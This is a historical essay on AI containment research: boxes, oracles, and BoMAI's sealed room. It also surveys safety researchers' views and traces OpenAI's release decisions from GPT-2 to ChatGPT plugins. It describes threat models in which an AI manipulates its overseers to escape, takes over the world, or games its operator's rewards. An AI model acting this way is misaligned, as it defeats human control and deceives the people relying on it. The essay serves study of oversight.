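Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, asked how researchers could safely test an AI whose abilities and motives they did not yet understand. They expected the first AGIs to appear in experiments and prudent teams to test these systems thoroughly before using them. But an AI that knows it is being tested has reasons to interfere with the test, so a team may not learn whether testing is safe until it has run the tests. A container would let the team experiment anyway and trust the results.

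They did not expect every developer to be prudent, since the first human-level system might surprise people who had designed it for a narrower job and taken few precautions. They also thought earlier proposals, including the cryptographic box that Christiano described in 2010, were too burdensome for competitive AGI projects. They therefore sorted containment measures into light, medium and heavy, by how much each would hinder developers. They thought the AI research of 2016 needed only light measures, and that developers were unlikely to adopt heavier ones. Their reasoning about boxes was much like Christiano's reasoning about competitiveness, and came several months before his essay on prosaic alignment.

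The same three researchers explained the purpose of containment more explicitly in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They agreed with critics that containment was "not a long-term solution for AI safety". They wanted it as a tool for developing systems with more robust safety properties, such as learning what people value and letting people correct mistakes. An AI with both properties would not need a container, but developers were very unlikely to get them right on the first try. They also worried that a researcher might break an inconvenient container to get on with the work, much as Uber's engineers switched off an emergency brake.

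Babcock and colleagues recommended isolating AI systems during training, which is compatible with wide deployment, and they did not rely on isolation for lasting safety. Their work is still good evidence that some researchers wanted to confine AI systems.

### Oracles that gain nothing by manipulation

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, supposed that the AI is perfectly confined and can affect the world only through its answers. The remaining danger is that it will use those answers to manipulate people into releasing it. Because nobody knew how good a future AI would be at manipulation, they assumed an oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible answer that would get it out.

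They proposed two designs. A "counterfactual oracle" can earn a reward only on rare, randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads its answer. On those occasions an automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the prediction. The rest of the time the oracle earns nothing, and people read its answer after it has shut down. In symbols,

reward = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people see it, o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it has to predict, and S is a score that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, so its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. The other design, a "low-bandwidth oracle", may only choose from a short list of answers that its users already consider safe.

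A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody consulted it, so its answers can mislead the people who do. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned its normal profit if the prediction stayed hidden, but if the public saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would normally earn 6, and was predicted to earn 6, therefore earned 7.8 when the prediction was published. The network's error in the hidden cases fell to zero, but publishing a prediction that was perfect for the hidden case always made it wrong, because the actual profit was then 30% higher.

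Armstrong and O'Rourke did not forecast that developers would build oracles, and they thought it unclear what precautions people would take when using them. But both designs rely on the oracle being isolated while in use. Changing the oracle's incentives makes its answers safer to read, but gives little protection if the AI can act on the world in other ways. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) considered a narrower kind of oracle that only performs mathematical computations, and presented it as a step towards safe superintelligent oracles.

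In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask either of his oracles. His announcement, *Contest*, called the oracle a "perennial suggestion" for safe AI but added that it was not safe in general. One entrant proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best future posts on the AI Alignment Forum, which would let researchers read their own future work early.

A commenter called cousin_it found a problem with asking an oracle to predict a message that people will write in the future. If the message is due next week and a hostile AI has taken over by then, the AI may be the one writing it, and a chain of such oracles could pass its words back from decades ahead. The commenter first thought that preventing this would require worldwide coordination, but after some discussion accepted that pausing the use of oracles at the right moments would be enough to break the chain.

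Armstrong announced the winners in 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Wei Dai won the prize for the counterfactual oracle and shared the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle. Armstrong also gave $50 to a contestant called evhub, who wanted to use oracles for Christiano's iterated amplification, and $50 to Christiano for criticising that idea.

### A sealed room and a theorem

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, relies most heavily on isolation. They started from the worry that a powerful reinforcement learning system might seize control of its own reward, which would give it a reason to neutralise anyone who might stop it.

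BoMAI, short for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence", runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It shows text on a screen, and the operator types in replies and rewards. When the operator opens the door, the episode ends and BoMAI gets no further reward for it. BoMAI plans only for its reward in the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has nothing to gain from doing so.

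Cohen and colleagues expected an advanced system to infer that a world existed outside the room, but argued that BoMAI would keep to its task even if it became omniscient.

However, BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it could learn something false. Because the computer stores rewards in its memory, BoMAI might form the theory that its reward is whatever the memory ends up containing, and that events outside the room could change this later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits all past experience as well as the truth does. If BoMAI believed it, it would have a reason to influence the outside world.

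Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by penalising theories that need a lot of memory. Before it has any experience, BoMAI gives each theory a weight that shrinks with the memory needed to predict events during an episode:

weight ∝ β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a theory that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight, other things being equal. An accurate theory needs to model only the room during an episode, and can work out what happened outside afterwards, when memory is unlimited. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward has to model both at once.

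A theory is "benign" if, under it, the current reward does not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions have caused. The theorem shows that BoMAI will almost certainly reach a point after which it always plans with a benign theory, provided that the memory penalty is severe enough and nobody has tampered with the computer. A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions, provided that the true theory is among those it considers.

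The safety result rests mainly on Cohen and colleagues' Space Requirements Assumption, which holds that every sufficiently accurate theory that is not benign needs more memory than the truth does. They did not prove this, though it sounds reasonable, and it has to hold even for strange theories that nobody has thought of. As indirect evidence, they cited a public leaderboard of learning programs. Among the programs that scored above the median, those for larger environments used more memory. The assumption also depends on no information leaving the room during an episode. Otherwise, an accurate theory might have to model the outside world as well, and it would lose its memory advantage.

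This is the clearest case of reliance on isolation from these years. Cohen and colleagues called BoMAI "wildly intractable", since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. They hoped that its design would guide practical systems later, but did not predict that developers would build such rooms. The theorem covers only BoMAI's eventual behaviour, and they had only informal arguments about its behaviour before then.

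### What Christiano and Wei Dai objected to

Cohen posted an early version, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, on the Alignment Forum and paid $365 in prizes for useful comments. Wei Dai received $180 and Christiano $145.

Wei Dai pointed out that BoMAI would try to please its operator rather than give correct answers. If the operator described some symptoms and asked whether they needed emergency treatment, BoMAI would have an incentive to answer no even if the true answer was yes, because an operator who hurried to hospital would open the door and end the rewards. Cohen conceded that BoMAI could only do tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room, so for hard questions it would give answers that merely sounded plausible. He hoped that people could safely experiment with the set-up until plausible answers and good ones were nearly the same, partly by having the AI argue against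 its own proposals, as in debate.

Christiano considered this the main problem with the design's competitiveness. Other people would have "more liberal AI advisors", he wrote, and anyone who relied on BoMAI would "quickly be left behind". He had made the same argument about restricted AI in 2016. But he also said it was reasonable to work on safety without attending to this kind of competitiveness.

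Christiano also objected to the theorem's reliance on a limit. An AI that acts on a false theory soon sees its predictions fail, and the theory loses weight. The AI can therefore make such a mistake only a finite number of times, so a proof about its eventual behaviour can hold even if one of those mistakes is a disaster. Cohen answered that his proof was meant to rule out dangerous theories without BoMAI ever trying them. Christiano was not convinced that it ruled out enough of them. Cohen later replaced several of the original assumptions, and the paper appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2020.

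### Prometheus

The most widely read isolated AI of the period was probably fictional. The physicist Max Tegmark opened his popular book *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) with a short story about the Omega Team, a group trying to build general AI inside a company. The rest of the company funds the work by selling narrow AI (*The Last Invention of Man*, extract in Nautilus, 2017). The Omegas expect their machine, Prometheus, to improve itself repeatedly and quickly learn every useful human skill. They keep it completely disconnected from the internet for security (sample of the French edition, Dunod).

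According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*, the Omegas then use Prometheus to build an entertainment empire, become immensely rich and reshape world politics through the news media. Prometheus stays isolated while its products spread around the world. Its isolation helps the Omegas keep control of it but doesn't help anyone else.

Tegmark's fourth chapter discusses slow takeoff and worlds with many competing powers as well as Prometheus. But he evidently found it natural that a careful team would isolate its AI if the team were far ahead of its rivals and the AI were improving very fast.

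### A minority programme or an old tradition?

The researchers and funders behind this work were close to the centre of AI safety. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, like Bostrom and Drexler, and was affiliated with MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, helped fund the 2016 containment paper. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Yampolskiy thanked Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute for funding his safety work. Cohen had a scholarship from Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders.

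Only eight people in total wrote the two containment papers, the oracle paper and the BoMAI paper. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "essentially no work" had gone into the technical side of stopping an AGI from hacking its way to the internet. Still, Shah's *AGI Safety Research Agendas* (2019) listed containment among the work people were doing on AGI safety.

One could read this research as an older tradition that continued alongside the main agendas. Armstrong had co-written the 2012 paper on oracles, and the 2016 containment paper drew on Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment. The papers were also only loosely connected. Armstrong and O'Rourke cited the containment work, but Cohen and colleagues, whose design put the AI in a sealed room, cited neither the containment papers nor the 2017 oracle paper.

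Judging by the attention it attracted, research on oracles and boxed agents seems somewhat better described as an active minority programme than as an exhausted tradition. Cohen and colleagues had a new result, and leading researchers spent time looking for its faults. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, appeared in 2021, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still discusses whether people should build AI as an oracle. Containment for testing had less momentum, and Yampolskiy himself reported in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that boxing was unlikely to succeed against powerful AI.

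### MIRI's limited AI

MIRI's own hopes fit neither description well. Its researchers wanted the first AGI to be "task-directed", meaning that it would do limited jobs under its operators' close control and have no open-ended goals of its own. They hoped a careful team would use it for one or a few jobs large enough to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe with AI, rather than put it to work throughout the economy. Yudkowsky called such a job a "pivotal act".

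This plan falls between isolation and wide deployment. The AI has to help change the world outside the laboratory, but one team would control it and use it sparingly. MIRI's researchers could therefore doubt that a box would hold a superintelligence and still reject Christiano's picture of aligned AI competing in an open market. The plan relies on the team being ahead of its rivals and on the AI staying within its task. A job that important may also require a very capable AI, the kind people would find hardest to keep within limits.

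## Surveys, literature reviews and researchers' own reports of consensus

In April 2018, Christiano wrote that there seemed to be "a tentative consensus" in favour of alignment over the alternatives. By alignment he meant making an AI that tries to do what its operator wants. This was narrower than Bostrom's "control problem", which covered every way of coping with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's. Alignment included only ways of avoiding that difference, so it left out methods such as keeping the AI in "a really secure box". A few researchers were still working on containers and oracles at the time.

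Christiano's claim is perhaps the closest anyone came in those years to saying that the field had moved on from confining AI systems, but it was about which approach researchers favoured. Someone could agree with him and still expect laboratories to isolate their systems, or want them to. In the discussion that followed, Christiano wrote that people should not use a definition to make some kinds of research look more or less urgent.

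### How much one researcher's report is worth

Christiano was well placed to know what his colleagues thought, because he worked at OpenAI, wrote papers with people at DeepMind and argued regularly with MIRI's researchers. He used to speak of "AI control", but switched to "alignment" in 2017 after an email exchange with several people at MIRI, one of whom disliked "control". He later said that his definition of alignment was narrower than the one in that exchange, mainly because it left out things like boxing. At least some of the people in the exchange therefore seem to have still counted boxing as part of alignment in 2017. But he thought that essentially all of MIRI's work fitted his narrower definition, which suggests that they agreed more in practice than in terminology.

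Christiano did not name anyone who shared the consensus, and he gave no numbers. When Bergal interviewed him in August 2019 for AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said of other alignment researchers, "I don't understand others' views that well". He was explaining why he was more optimistic than most of them, and isolating AI in boxes had not come up. But if he was unsure what his colleagues thought about the size of the risk, he may also have misjudged what they thought about isolation.

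According to AI Impacts, the interview also showed that Christiano cared more than MIRI about making aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI, while MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. Such an AI is easier to restrict because its owners do not need it to compete in an open market. A consensus in favour of alignment could therefore include people who disagreed about how much freedom an aligned AI should have.

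In 2019, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI would make the future about 10% worse in expectation, though he warned that he had more or less made the number up. One reason it wasn't higher was that, if researchers failed to solve the problem, people might decline to build AI that would destroy everything they valued. He thought this more likely if somebody could explain the danger clearly enough to convince a broad group of people. In 2016 he had worried that a few defectors would undo any agreement to restrict AI, and he still considered such restraint fragile in 2019.

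In *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll (2018) found no single accepted definition of AI alignment but noted that Christiano's had gained "a decent amount of traction", which gives some independent support for its spread. Carroll compared methods by the signal the AI learns from, what they assume about people, what they produce and how well they scale. Confining an AI in a box has no obvious place in this scheme, because it does not teach the AI anything.

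Wei Dai disputed Christiano's usage, arguing that MIRI and Arbital had earlier used "alignment" in a broader sense that included problems such as helping people understand their own values. Because the word had several meanings, we can't measure the decline of isolation by counting researchers who said they worked on alignment. Some may have had Christiano's exclusion in mind, and others may never have heard of it.

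### Counting the work on isolation

Literature reviews allow a rough count of the work on each approach. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) was meant to give newcomers an up-to-date collection of references on AGI safety. It discusses boxes and oracles in two paragraphs under the heading "Other", near the end of its section on designs for safe AGI.

Everitt and colleagues explained that people can turn almost any AGI into an oracle by restricting its contact with the world. They doubted that these restrictions would contain a highly intelligent AGI, but thought they might still be useful for a more limited one. They also described homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. If developers encrypt an AGI this way, its predictions and actions also come out encrypted, and an operator with the secret key decides which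 of them to read.

A work counts as about isolation if Everitt and colleagues cited it in those two paragraphs, and the total is every entry in their reference list. The table also shows two narrower totals, because the full list includes old philosophy, newspaper articles and government reports.

| Works counted | Cited on boxes and oracles | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reference list | 7 | 210 | 3.3% |
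| Only works dated 2016–2018 | 5 | 134 | 3.7% |
| Only works cited in the section on designs for safe AGI | 7 | 97 | 7.2% |

For comparison, 59 of the 97 works in the last row are listed under value specification, or getting an AGI to pursue the right goals. Some of those are general machine learning papers, so the comparison exaggerates how much more safety research addressed goals than boxing, but the difference is still large.

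Some of the rule's inclusions and omissions are doubtful. It counts Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment and a 2016 paper called *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, both of which Everitt and colleagues cited as reasons to think a box might fail. It leaves out Chalmers's 2010 paper and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which also discuss isolation, because the two paragraphs don't cite them for that purpose. Adding them would raise the first figure to 9 of 210, or about 4%. The reference list also has gaps. It includes the 2017 guidelines on containment by Babcock and colleagues but not their longer 2016 discussion of the problem. None of these corrections would bring the share close to a tenth of the list.

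Everitt and colleagues also compared the research agendas of MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute. They picked out seven groups of problems that came up repeatedly:

- value specification
- reliability, or making an agent that keeps pursuing the goals it was designed with
- corrigibility, meaning whether an AI cooperates when people try to correct it
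- security
- safe learning
- intelligibility, or making the AI's decisions understandable
- consequences for society

Isolation is not one of them. The closest is security, which includes putting AGI in a sandbox, but the sandbox is meant to protect the AGI from attackers. This comparison is probably better evidence than the count of references, since organisations write agendas to say what they think matters most.

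Even so, an idea's small share of the literature doesn't show that few researchers support it. Hutter co-wrote a review that gave boxes only two paragraphs, but he hadn't lost interest in isolation. A year later he co-wrote the paper on BoMAI, the AI in a sealed room.

Reviewers also leave out topics for reasons unrelated to their importance. Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, covered about two years of work in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. Even the long version, at about 8,300 words, barely touches on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model) or adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool one). His main reason was that he had not followed those fields closely enough to summarise them well. AI safety researchers had not abandoned interpretability in 2019, so a topic's absence from a review like his is weak evidence that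 they had dropped it.

### Papers, citations and money

A bibliography that tries to include everything should depend less on one reviewer's reading. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) collected research on the safety of "transformative" AI. They aimed for nearly complete coverage of formal research published since 2016 by 17 organisations with a safety focus, which came to about 360 items. The database also includes about 570 other items, including older work and blog posts, for which they don't claim complete coverage.

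Riedel and Deibel sorted all of this into two categories, technical safety and "meta" safety, which covers subjects such as forecasting and governance. Their published figures therefore can't show how much of the work concerned isolation. Someone could reclassify the work by title, but the uneven coverage would bias the result. The nearly complete part excludes containment papers by university researchers with no tie to the 17 organisations. It also excludes most of Christiano's essays, because Riedel and Deibel's coverage of blog posts was, in their words, "very haphazard".

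The database is more useful for deciding who belonged to the mainstream. In 2019 it contained 92 formal papers on technical safety, and the 17 organisations produced 73 of them (79%). The true share must be lower, since Riedel and Deibel searched less thoroughly for work from elsewhere. They named the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors to technical safety. They also warned that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance.

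Ranking organisations by spending gives a different order. MIRI, the largest organisation that worked only on alignment, spent about $6 million in 2019, compared with about $2 million at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. OpenAI and DeepMind are hard to rank this way because most of their spending went on making AI more capable. In late 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a particular reason to release them, so counts of papers from 2019 give very little weight to one of the field's best-funded groups.

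Whether the mainstream is measured by papers or by money affects the answer to the larger question. It consists largely of organisations whose published methods did not depend on isolating an AI in use, if papers are the measure. If money is the measure, it includes a group that hoped for a limited AI under close control and did not publish most of its research. Even the mainstream measured by papers was not uniform, since the Future of Humanity Institute employed both Drexler, who thought nobody could box most of the world's AI, and Armstrong, who designed oracles.

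### What surveys asked

Asking researchers directly would avoid most of these difficulties, but earlier surveys covered other topics. Everitt and colleagues describe three, which were mainly about when AGI would arrive. The largest group of respondents they report was 352 people who had presented work at two machine-learning conferences in 2015. Their median date for AI that could do every task better than human workers was 2061. Another survey also covered outcomes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, philosophers of AI and people in other speculative fields put the chance of an "existential catastrophe" at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. Few of these people worked on safety, so their answers would be weak evidence of mainstream views in AI safety even if the surveys had covered boxed AI.

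Clarke, apc (Carlier's username) and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, questioned the relevant group, prominent researchers in AI safety and governance. They wrote to 135 of them in August 2020, and 75 (56%) replied. The researchers came from organisations such as MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, and some were independent. The published list of organisations does not include OpenAI or DeepMind, but it gives only examples.

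Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and to divide the probability among several explanations:

- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world, as in a well-known scenario from Bostrom's book.
- Many AI systems seek influence and then fail together, as in the second part of Christiano's "What failure looks like".
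- AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, as in the first part.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans much worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.
- Something else happens.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. Individual researchers' answers varied far more than these medians. The middle half of the answers for the single hostile AI scenario ranged from 5% to 20%, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents were also not very confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing at random.

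Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the scenario of a single hostile AI. Clarke and colleagues observed that nearly all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, roughly the period of Christiano's and Drexler's writing. The change may reflect researchers coming to picture many AI systems spread through society. But Clarke and colleagues cautioned that respondents might have decided that some other catastrophe would come first, without finding the older scenario any less plausible.

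The survey alone can't prove that a majority of the 135 researchers contacted had lowered their estimate, because 60 of them did not reply. About 52 of the 75 respondents (69%) had lowered theirs. The share of all 135 would be 39% if none of the other 60 had done so and 83% if all of them had, and the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

The way the question was asked makes the answers even harder to apply to isolation. The scenario covers both a hostile AI that takes over after escaping from a box and one that was connected to the internet from the start. Respondents were also told to assume that a catastrophe had happened. If a researcher expected every laboratory to isolate its most powerful systems and thought this would work 95% of the time, her answers would describe only the other 5% of cases and would not show that she trusted isolation.

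No survey from 2016–2019 seems to have asked AI safety researchers whether developers would isolate powerful AI, whether they should, or whether the researchers' own plans depended on isolation. The available numbers suggest that isolation received a small part of the field's published attention. They fit Christiano's report of a consensus on what to work on, but they do not show how many researchers expected AI to be connected to the world or thought it should be.

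## How laboratories released models, from OpenAI's founding to tool use

The laboratories that employed many AI safety researchers had to decide how much contact their models would have with the world. Such decisions can lose a company money or damage its reputation, so they may show what its leaders were prepared to accept more clearly than an essay would. OpenAI publicly explained most of its important releases, so its record is particularly full.

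### Distributing AI and distributing its benefits

OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit research company on 11 December 2015. In the version of the announcement now on its website, OpenAI wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original sentence ended "as is possible safely", according to two copies from the time, Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The founders therefore wanted wide deployment within whatever limits safety required, which was compatible with keeping the most powerful systems confined.

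Fortune (2026), which reviewed the company's filings, found slightly different wording for 2016 and 2017, when OpenAI said it wanted to distribute AI's benefits, not AI itself, as widely and evenly as possible. A company can distribute benefits and still keep its AI isolated while using it, which it couldn't do if it had promised to distribute the AI. For example, an oracle in a sealed room could design a cheap medicine that helps millions of people who never use the oracle.

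The company's Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* covered as new on 10 April 2018, also promises "broadly distributed benefits". But OpenAI clearly had deployment in mind in other passages, which define AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and promise to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. OpenAI also expected AI to have a broad impact on society before AGI, much as Christiano did in his forecast of the same year.

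OpenAI expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. On an early page about its mission, it had already mentioned future "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". Such secrecy limits people's access to AI without isolating the AI from the world, so a company could keep a model secret from outsiders and still run it on the open internet.

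### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

Ten months after the Charter, on 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code, and publish only a much smaller version. It called this an experiment and was not sure the decision was right.

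In May it settled on a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time so that people could study the effects of each.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version open to the public | Share of full size | What else had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | OpenAI announced the full model but withheld it |
| May | 355 million | 23% | OpenAI began sharing the two larger versions with selected partners |
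| August | 774 million | 50% | OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The full model came out on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported.)

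OpenAI was worried about what people would do with GPT-2. In its announcement, it listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. Brundage and colleagues had described dangers of this sort in their 2018 report on malicious use, and Brundage also signed the announcement. OpenAI did not suggest there that GPT-2 might escape or act on its own.

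During the delay, researchers also studied how people judged GPT-2's writing and how they could misuse the model. Kreps and McCain at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the best of GPT-2's output. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November, OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. Readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size version 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

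OpenAI ended the delay by publishing the weights, after which it could no longer control who ran the model or what they connected it to, so the delay should not be counted as a case of isolation. Publishing the weights made sense if the danger was misuse and little misuse had appeared, but not if OpenAI had feared the model itself. Later writers also understood the delay as preparation for misuse and other harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says developers use the time between stages to watch for malicious users and study potential harms, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the release of the smaller GPT-2 as a way to "buy time", including time for society to adapt.

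The episode also illustrates Drexler's argument that one laboratory cannot contain a capability that others can build. OpenAI admitted in February that other researchers could reproduce its results, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first. By August, the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the model OpenAI was still withholding.

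### GPT-3 behind an interface

In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors. OpenAI said it would focus on "developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to put off working out how to make a return until it had created safe AGI. Anyone who took this literally could have expected OpenAI to keep its strongest models in-house for years. On 11 June 2020, the company began offering access to GPT-3, a much more capable language model than GPT-2.

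OpenAI kept the weights on its own computers. Customers sent text through an application programming interface (API) and received the model's continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, smaller businesses could not afford to run such large models themselves, and the company could cut off customers who misused the model, which is impossible once the weights are public.

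At first only approved customers could use the interface. Before launching a product, they had to pass a review in which OpenAI asked how open-ended it was, who would use it and how they planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI also suggested keeping a person involved, limiting the length and subject of texts, filtering the output and monitoring use.

OpenAI described the interface as "text in, text out". It connected GPT-3 to companies such as Reddit and Quizlet, whose software could do whatever they had programmed it to do with the text. A boxed oracle also has a narrow channel, but that channel is supposed to lead only to a few careful operators. OpenAI's restrictions were meant to control customers, and were close to the "central access licensing" that Brundage and colleagues had suggested.

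OpenAI also expected to learn from deployment. It thought that "safely deploying powerful AI systems in the world will be hard to get right" and wanted to see what problems arose in practice. This almost reverses Chalmers's plan to study an AI in a sealed world first. In a comment on open models to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) repeated its earlier statement that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It called its method "iterative deployment", meaning it gradually gives people more capable AI and adjusts as problems appear.

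The method did not commit OpenAI to releasing every model. Under the safety framework OpenAI described in the same comment, it would not deploy a model it rated a "High" or "Critical" risk unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". Keeping such models internal until they were safer is compatible with isolating them during testing.

### Who made these decisions

A release is the best evidence about the people who signed it. The seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement included two well-known safety researchers, Dario Amodei, the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Brundage. The policy they defended dealt with misuse and did not mention containment. But this shows only that they saw no need to isolate GPT-2, whose stories often became incoherent.

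The views of the rest of the staff are harder to infer. An employee can oppose a launch and lose the argument, or accept it because the company needs the money. Revenue was the first reason OpenAI gave for selling access to GPT-3. An employee can also believe that a superhuman AI should be confined and still work happily on a chatbot, since nobody expects the chatbot to escape.

Researchers outside OpenAI had no say in its release decisions, and some of them objected. The best-known complaints about GPT-2 came from people who wanted more openness, as in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. MIRI, by contrast, had decided a few months earlier to keep most of its own results private. Anyone who inferred the field's opinions from OpenAI's products would miss both groups' views.

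Christiano's argument about competition implies that companies will release their models whatever their safety researchers believe. This is a further reason for caution, because the more his argument explains the releases, the weaker they are as evidence of what those researchers believed.

### Search engines, browsers and plugins

The models of 2019 and 2020 produced text, and people, or software written around the models, carried out any actions. That began to change in 2021. On 16 July, Facebook AI Research announced *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), a chatbot that searched the internet during a conversation, and published it for anyone to use.

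The same laboratory taught models to search in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021). The researchers hired pairs of people to hold 9,633 conversations in which one person could use a search engine. That person searched before about 85% of their turns. The researchers then trained models to take that person's role. One model reads the conversation and writes a search query, and a second reads the top five results and writes the reply.

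In the experiments, the models had less contact with the internet than the paper's title suggests. Bing returned a list of addresses, but the text of each page came from a copy of the web stored in November 2020. Komeili and colleagues used the stored copy to compare their method fairly with methods that searched only that copy, and didn't present it as a safety measure.

In December 2021, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a simple text-based web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and its progress so far, and replied with a command to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, go back, find a phrase on the page or quote a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer with the quoted passages as references.

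The training had several stages:

1. People used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and a second model learned to predict their choices, as in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues.
3. For each new question, the strongest version wrote 64 answers and gave the one that the second model scored highest.

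People preferred the resulting answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time. On a set of questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative.

Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but it helped less than choosing among many answers, so they left it out of their main models. Reinforcement learning also worried them more than the other training methods. If WebGPT had been able to fill in forms on web pages, they wrote, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. A model that happened to do this during reinforcement learning would probably have learned to repeat it. They thought WebGPT posed very little risk of this kind, because it could only send search queries and follow existing links,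 and was far from capable enough to get around those limits.

OpenAI gave WebGPT live access to the web during training and when it answered questions. This is direct evidence that a leading laboratory was willing to train a language model in contact with the world, as Leike and colleagues had imagined in 2018 when they mentioned an agent with a browser. But the WebGPT team also wrote that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise with their capabilities, "even at train time", and suggested tripwire tests. They therefore recommended starting with something close to isolation for a strong model, though they had rejected isolation for WebGPT, a weak one.

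Nakano and colleagues thanked Christiano and Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, for suggesting the project, and other researchers soon argued over whether it had been wise. Because the idea came partly from Christiano, the project is better evidence of what he thought acceptable than OpenAI's product launches are.

Fifteen months later, on 23 March 2023, OpenAI made tool use a commercial product by introducing plugins for its chatbot ChatGPT. The plugins let the model look up current information, run calculations and use other companies' services. The first partners included Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable and Slack. OpenAI released the plugins gradually, saying it wanted to study their use, their effects and the alignment problems they raised.

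Isolation reappeared in this product as an engineering precaution. The browsing plugin ran in "an isolated service", separate from the rest of OpenAI's computers, according to a passage quoted in *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps to Generative AI* (2023). TechCrunch reported that a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs, worked in a "sandboxed, firewalled environment". The same chatbot could browse the web with one tool and work behind a firewall with another because OpenAI chose a level of isolation for each tool, much as Drexler had proposed setting limits for each component.

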